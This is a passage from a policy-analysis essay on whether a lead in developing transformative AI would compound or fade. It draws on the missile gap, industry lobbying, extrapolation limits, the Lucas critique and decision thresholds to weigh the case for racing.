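| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 78% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 83% |

Most of the models varied much less in how they played than people did. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human figures, but in a second analysis, based on individual moves, about half of its games fitted no common pattern. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the distance between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. A researcher who used one of these models as a substitute for people could conclude that competitors are very cautious or very reckless, depending on the model.

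We also don't know how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22 per cent of the time. The larger models may do much better, but without the same test we can't tell whether a cautious model has weighed the risk or is just reacting to the word "unsafe".

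### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American leaders faced much higher stakes and badly overestimated a rival. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Strategists feared such a force could destroy American bombers on the ground, so the supposed lead seemed large and potentially decisive.

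By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number of operational missiles was probably about four, and the United States had been ahead all along.

The error came partly from estimating what Soviet factories could build rather than what they were building. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged it by boasting about his missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, also produced higher estimates than the Army and Navy did.

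The supposed missile gap affected policy before and after the evidence changed. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, but he sped up American missile programmes and agreed to station shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In February 1961, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there wasn't one. The next month, Kennedy asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and double the capacity to build Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

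The mistaken belief in a Soviet missile lead was only one reason for this expansion, since missiles that could survive an attack were useful however many the Soviet Union had. But the expansion left the Soviet Union far behind, which was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba, the move that led to the 1962 crisis.

Satellites could settle arguments about a rival's missiles because they could photograph the launch sites. A government worried about a rival's secret AI model has no comparable way to check. Even if it knew exactly how many months ahead the rival was, it would still have to judge how much advantage that lead would give.

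### Companies that promote the race

AI companies, like the Air Force in the 1950s, can benefit when a government fears a rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the industry has since 2017 used competition with China to argue for its interests. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

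The defence suppliers Scale AI and Palantir used the same argument to call for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

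Investors can also benefit. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

This record shows that companies promoted the idea of a race and had reasons to. Their effect on policy is harder to establish, because officials had their own reasons to worry about China, including its published plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and another research centre that the article lists among the influences on the Biden administration.

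An interested party can still be right, and the article accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Whether a lead in AI would be decisive depends on the technology and on how rivals respond, not on a company's profits. Companies also know things about their own systems that outsiders don't.

A company's motive for claiming that the first-mover advantage is very large affects how much we learn from the claim. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that the advantage is that large. If the company would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent of the time when it was false, the claim should raise our estimate only to 60 per cent. If the company would always say so, true or not, we learn nothing.

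A company's statements are more informative when they go against its own interest, but such cases can be hard to identify. Amodei's support for slower AI development looks like one, since Anthropic earns money by selling better models. But a slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect a company already near the front.

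## How far the estimates carry over to transformative AI

A good estimate of the first-mover advantage could correct mistaken beliefs about it, but all the measured figures come from other technologies or from AI much weaker than transformative AI. Analysts have to extrapolate to apply them to transformative AI.

### What extrapolation requires

Extrapolation is reliable if the same mechanism operates in the old and new cases, its parameters (the numbers that set its strength) stay stable, and the new case lies within or near the range of the data.

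Different mechanisms can produce the same value of W. A brand might keep its customers because they trust it, and a state might keep its lead because its AI speeds up research. Both could have a W of 0.4, but we would learn nothing about the state from more precise data about brands.

It is hard to judge how stable the estimates are because an analyst has to decide which quantity stays constant, and the model gives no basis for choosing. Gan infers the reward for arriving early, meaning how much it helps a laboratory win, from an assumed takeoff of 18 months. With a takeoff of 36 months, the result depends on that choice. If the reward stays the same, laboratories put 33 per cent of their computing power into capability research and the risk of catastrophe is 66 per cent. If the research share stays at 50 per cent, the risk stays at 75 per cent and the reward must be larger.

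Estimates beyond the range of the data depend on the curve an analyst chooses. Agarwal and Gort found that a pioneer had its market to itself for almost 33 years around 1900 and for 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986. A straight line through these two averages reaches zero in about 1985, so it gives later innovations a negative lead, which is impossible. A curve that falls by the same percentage each year gives about nine months for 2026. That is close to the lags between today's AI models, but both curves fit the two averages equally well.

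The table applies the three conditions to four of the figures that analysts might carry over.

| Input | Same mechanism? | Stable parameters? | Within the range of the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation lags (3.4 years in the latest period) | Partly. Rivals still hire staff and copy products, but they can also steal a finished model or train on its outputs | No. The average lag fell by about 90 per cent during the 20th century | No. None of the innovations automated research |
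| Market share gains (W of about 0.3 to 0.4 in the early studies) | For companies, partly. For states, no, because security does not depend on market share | No. Pioneers did worse where technology changed quickly | No. Each product was a small part of the economy |
| Nuclear monopoly (49 months) | Partly. A leader could again threaten its rivals, but the main rivals now have nuclear weapons | Unknown. One case cannot show how much the outcome varies | Partly. The military stakes are similar, but atomic bombs did not speed up research |
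| Present test-score lags (4 to 8 months) | Yes, until AI does most AI research | Doubtful. The lag depends on access to American models and chips | Yes for models slightly better than today's, no for transformative AI |

An input that fails a condition can still be useful for a narrower purpose. We cannot estimate W from the nuclear monopoly, but it is a counterexample to the claim that sole possession of a powerful new weapon always brings political control. The failures bias the estimates in different directions. Followers can copy a finished AI model more easily than a factory, which would make the advantage smaller than the historical estimates, while AI that speeds up research could make it larger.

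Test-score lags come closest to meeting the conditions, so it matters why followers have stayed close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner's (2025) argument that each further advance takes more computing power and data than the last, so extending the frontier is harder than catching up with it. If progress keeps depending on these inputs, followers could stay close even when AI is far more capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may change if AI finds much more efficient algorithms and then uses them to find still better ones.

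Arguments against a large advantage depend on the same conditions. Ding and Dafoe (2023) conclude from earlier general-purpose technologies that a lead in AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. This conclusion carries over only if people still have to learn to use AGI and ordinary factories still have to build the equipment.

### When behaviour adapts

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a parameter can change just when a government starts to rely on it. A relation estimated from past data reflects how people behaved under the policies of the time. When the policy changes, people revise their expectations and behave differently, so the old relation may no longer hold. In the best-known example, unemployment before the 1970s tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But once workers and companies came to expect inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and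 in the 1970s several countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

Gan's model contains a similar effect. Suppose each month of safety research produces 25 per cent more knowledge. If laboratories kept using 50 per cent of their computing power for capability research, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But because the extra knowledge makes speed less dangerous, they raise that share to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. An analyst who assumed unchanged behaviour would overestimate the benefit by about a third.

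Secrecy could change the lag between leader and follower in the same way. Present lags arose while American companies were selling access to many of their best models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race encourages secrecy, because developers want to stop competitors from copying important ideas. A government that thought a seven-month lead was too short might tell its laboratories to stop selling their best models, and the seven-month figure would then no longer apply. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that China's lag would roughly double without American help, although China would probably also spend more on espionage.

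The new lag would be hard to see. Suppose secrecy increases the true lag from 7 to 12 months, but the leader now releases its models 9 months after finishing them, while the follower releases its own immediately. Public tests would show a lag of 3 months, and an analyst relying on them would conclude that the follower was catching up.

Export controls raise the same problem. Sytsma models one such policy, full-stack denial, as a fixed change in the parameters, with no response from the restricted bloc. At medium strength, the policy cuts learning by doing (β) and reinvestment in hardware (μ) by a fifth, and makes gaps in technology and hardware close faster. The table, calculated from Sytsma's equations, shows what happens if the restricted bloc (the leader in this model) responds by doubling the share of its extra income it spends on hardware. The starting values are invented, and the calculation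 assumes fast investment and a shortage of hardware.

| Case | β | μ | λx | λh | Long-run change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.20 | Grows 0.8% a year |
| Controls, no response | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.22 | Shrinks 5.8% a year |
| Controls, reinvestment doubles | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.19 | −0.22 | Grows 1.6% a year |

The controls turn a growing lead into a shrinking one if there is no response, but with a response the lead grows faster than it would have without controls. Whether a bloc would respond so strongly is a political question, but Sytsma considers a μ of 0.08 possible.

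The response would also take time. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. An estimate of how far controls set China back might therefore stay accurate for a few years, until new Chinese factories opened. A government that needs only a short delay can rely on it more than a government that hopes for a permanent lead.

A state takeover of AI laboratories would change several parameters. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Such a programme might merge competing laboratories, classify their research and stop their staff from joining rivals. Past imitation lags would then be a poor guide to how quickly a foreign rival could follow, because they depended partly on people changing jobs. Gan's figure for the reward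 to arriving early would not apply either, because it describes companies competing for a commercial prize.

A government takeover could make the lead longer or shorter. The programme would have more chips than any one company, but it would lose the pressure of domestic competition, and secrecy might stop its researchers from learning from one another. Other states might conclude from the takeover that Washington expected a decisive advantage, and respond with their own programmes or with sabotage. We cannot tell from private laboratories' data which of these effects would be largest.

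Economists who accept Lucas's argument try to base their estimates on the quantities that policy changes affect least. In an AI race, those are more likely to be physical limits, such as how many experiments a given stock of chips can run, than habits, such as how soon companies publish their findings. Even physical limits might change if AI designed better chips or built factories faster.

### Models that share their assumptions

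An analyst who distrusts historical comparisons might look for agreement between models instead. Agreement is strong evidence only if the models could easily have disagreed. If several estimates have the same margin of error and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging two of them gives only about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates, and averaging five gives about as much as 1.2.

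The AI race models use closely related inputs. Gan draws the takeoff length and risk levels from the AI Futures Project's scenario and describes them as judgments. Sytsma derives the highest value of λx from Eth and Davidson's forecasts of automated research.

Both models assume that AI could greatly speed up AI research. Gan makes research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff for the same computing power, while Sytsma uses a fourfold speed-up to set the top of the range. In both models, a short head start can become a large gap in capability. Because this result partly follows from the shared assumption, the models' agreement doesn't confirm that assumption. Testing it would require independent evidence, such as measurements of how much faster laboratories make discoveries with AI than without it.

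The forecasts behind these inputs also change. Three months after publishing its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder, the milestone at which Gan's takeoff begins, from late 2029 to an earlier date. Gan's results depend on the length of the takeoff, not on its starting date, but forecasts of the length also vary widely. Gan cites one forecast with a 10 per cent chance of a takeoff longer than 3.6 years and another with the same chance of a takeoff longer than 15.5 years.

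One of Gan's main conclusions, about why racing adds danger, depends on a borrowed number, the risk at full speed. With a 75 per cent risk, Gan attributes 65 per cent of the extra danger to the contest for the prize, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. With a 25 per cent risk, that share falls to 44 per cent, and the main cause is instead that each laboratory ignores most of the risk its research creates for the others. A policy aimed at the size of the prize would therefore look like the best remedy only at the higher risk.

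### What simulations over wide ranges can show

Sytsma used wide ranges so that the results would not depend on one contested set of parameters. This works well for finding thresholds. The condition for the development flywheel, βρ > λxλz, applies wherever its assumptions hold, regardless of how likely each parameter value is. A single simulated race that reaches a 100-fold gap without a positive λx shows that the model allows such a race.

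Testing wide ranges can also show which parameters deserve more research. Sytsma widened the range for the yearly loss of capital value from 7–12 per cent to 1–25 per cent and found no material change in how often decisive advantages appeared. Better data on that parameter would therefore add little, while better data on λx could change the result completely. However, λx matters most partly because its range includes large positive values, while the ranges for the corresponding rates of deployment and hardware include only negative ones.

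The simulations cannot establish how likely an outcome is, because their results depend on how the analyst chooses to draw values from a range. Drawing every value equally often is one choice, and an analyst with the same evidence could make another. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the draws are positive and 25 per cent are above 0.30. If we instead draw the speed of catching up evenly from 0 to 0.30 and the boost from automated research evenly from 0 to 0.50, then subtract the first from the second, the range is the same, but 70 per cent of the draws are positive and only 13 per cent are above 0.30.

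Increasing the number of runs from 4,000 to 4 million would give a very precise share of runs above any threshold, but that share would still depend on the chosen parameter ranges. The runs also hold each parameter constant for 20 years, although Sytsma acknowledges that learning by doing might become stronger as AI improves and that new bottlenecks might replace old ones.

### How likely must it be that leads compound?

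Even without a reliable probability, we can work out how high it would have to be to justify a decision. Suppose leads either fade, in which case W is 0.1, or compound, in which case W is 0.9. These values are invented. In the earlier example with 20 years of gains, they correspond to a follower that gets the technology 2 or 18 years late.

If q is the probability that leads compound, the expected advantage is

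0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

In the earlier example of two evenly matched competitors, rushing against a cautious rival was worthwhile only if W was above 0.7. The expected advantage is above 0.7 only when q is above 75 per cent. A competitor that sees a 60 per cent chance that leads compound should therefore hold back, even though it considers compounding more likely than not.

The next table gives the probability needed for other values of W.

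| W if leads fade | W if leads compound is 0.8 | W if leads compound is 0.9 | W if leads compound is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 75% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 40% |

The probability of compounding needed to justify rushing depends as much on the case in which leads fade as on the case in which they compound. If the leader could gain half of the prize before its lead faded, for example by signing long contracts or claiming scarce resources, a 50 per cent chance of compounding would be enough. If W were below 0.7 even when leads compounded, no probability would justify rushing.

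The rival's behaviour matters even more. If the rival is already rushing and the risk of disaster depends on who wins, the threshold for W falls from 0.7 to about 0.33. With the original values of 0.1 and 0.9, the required probability falls from 75 to 29 per cent. Two governments that agree on how AI works could therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about whether their rivals are rushing.

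This calculation assumes that a rushed system is equally dangerous whether leads compound or fade. But if leads compound because AI is rapidly improving itself, rushing may also be more dangerous. Suppose the risk of disaster from a rushed system is 12 per cent if leads compound and 10 per cent if they fade. Against a cautious rival, the required probability then rises from 75 to 91 per cent. If the risk when leads compound is 15 per cent, rushing is never worthwhile. An analyst who raises the estimate of W because of an intelligence explosion but leaves the danger unchanged would overstate the case for racing.

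Gaps would grow in about 79 per cent of Sytsma's simulation runs, but that share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it cannot be read as the probability that leads compound.

### Deciding before the data arrive

The best argument for extrapolating anyway is that governments cannot wait for better data. The strongest evidence that leads compound would be a lead that was already compounding, and by then the follower might be unable to respond. Sytsma argues that waiting for certainty is itself a strategic choice, and that the harm from waiting grows at an increasing rate. A government also cannot avoid relying on an estimate. If it allows chip sales because it has no proof that a lead matters, it is acting as though W were small.

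In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies claimed in a letter that companies were close to fully automating AI research, according to the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also says there is evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but that it is less clear how much automation would speed up AI capabilities. It still recommends preparing, beginning with thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks.

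Urgency is a good reason to act on imperfect evidence, but it does not make a weak estimate stronger. Nor is it a reason to choose speed over caution, since a disaster could be as irreversible as a lost race. A government that cannot wait needs an estimate that shows how its decision depends on what it doesn't know. Such an estimate would give a threshold for each decision, a range for the current probability, and the observations that would change that range.

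Rushing in the example above required a 75 per cent probability that leads compound, but preparation can be worthwhile at a much lower one. If a monitoring programme costs 1 unit and would save 10 units if leads turned out to compound, its expected savings exceed its cost at any probability above 10 per cent. A government that puts the probability somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent therefore doesn't need a more exact figure to decide that it should fund the programme and should not rush against a cautious rival.

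Analysts should also state in advance how much each observation would count. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that leads compound, and then sees something three times as likely if leads compound as if they fade. Its probability should rise to 67 per cent, still below the threshold for rushing. A second observation of the same strength would raise it to 86 per cent, but only if it was independent of the first, so two benchmark reports based on the same models should not count twice.

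Sytsma recommends tracking how fast AI use is spreading, how much income goes back into hardware and how much developers learn from deployment. These are sensible indicators of leads that grow through investment and use, but they do not directly measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which mainly determines the sign of λx. A government would learn more by also comparing how quickly the leader and the follower improve their algorithms, with and without AI. Compounding becomes less likely if the follower's research soon speeds up as much as the leader's, and more likely if the difference in speed keeps growing after both have automated. For this comparison, laboratories would have to give evaluators access to unreleased systems and research records, because public test scores would arrive too late.
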